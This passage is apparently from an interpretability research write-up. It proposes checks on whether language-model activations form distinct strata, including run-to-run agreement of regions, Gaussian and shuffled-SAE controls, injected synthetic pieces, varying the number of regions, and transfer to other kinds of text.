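The same index would work for a local dictionary. One would train the model several times, assign the same held-out tokens to regions in every run, and compare the assignments. One would then compare the subspaces spanned by the axes of matching regions. Runs that all start from the same k-means centroids could agree for that reason alone, so one would need to choose the starting values carefully.

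If activations form a few strata and the method can find them, each fit should recover the same regions, provided the number of regions is about right. A model with ten regions, fit to a line that pierces a plane, might give one region to the line and cut the plane into nine patches, which could differ from fit to fit. The line would still recur, so it is better to check each region separately than to rely on an average over all of them.

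However, recurring regions don't prove the existence of strata. If a single Gaussian cloud is much longer in one direction than in the others, k-means with two centroids will cut it across the middle in nearly every run. Agreement between runs would be almost perfect, although the cloud has no gap and no strata of different dimension.

### Controls for a claim of strata

A useful control is to repeat the whole analysis on data without strata, such as Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Dividing the data will seem to help even there, because cutting a Gaussian in half at its mean leaves each half with only 36% of the original variance perpendicular to the cut. To count as evidence of strata, the gain should be larger on the real activations than on the Gaussian samples.

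Activations made of sparse sums of atoms could also pass this control without forming a few distinct regions, because such sums are not Gaussian either. A stricter control would take the codes of a trained SAE and shuffle each atom's weights separately among the tokens. Each atom would be as common and as strong as before, but atoms would no longer tend to occur together. If a local model did just as well on activations rebuilt from the shuffled codes, its regions would not reflect any particular grouping of concepts.

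The comparison should also test whether the method can detect strata. One test is to add artificial pieces of known dimension, such as 3, 10 and 30, to the real activations, with a realistic amount of noise. The method should assign the added points to the right pieces and rank the pieces correctly by dimension. Some pieces should be rare and some should cross, because load balancing and neighbour counts work poorly in these cases. If the method misses the added pieces, its failure to find strata in the real activations is weak evidence that there are none.

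Varying the number of regions helps to distinguish strata from curvature. If the data lie on a few flat pieces, the error should drop steeply until every piece has its own region, then level off. If the data lie on a curved surface, the error keeps falling at a steady rate. Going from four arcs to eight on the circle divided the error by 16, and doubling again would do the same. The estimated dimensions should also stay about the same as regions are added. If they change whenever the boundaries move, they depend more on how the data were divided than on the data themselves.

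Finally, the regions should remain valid on text other than the training text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet. For instance, no atom should be active only when a certain other atom is active. Because of this, an SAE tends to replace a broad concept and its special cases with the special cases alone, even if the language model represents both. Real SAEs met the conditions on their training data, but failed them increasingly as the test data became less similar to it. This suggests that a dictionary partly describes its training text.

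Regions could depend on their training text in the same way. One could test this by fitting a local model to one collection, such as web pages, and applying it unchanged to others, such as novels, code and legal documents. Some regions might receive few activations from the new text, which is expected if their subject never comes up. If regions don't depend on the training text, those that do receive activations should have about the same dimension as before, and their own axes should still fit those activations better than other regions' axes do.
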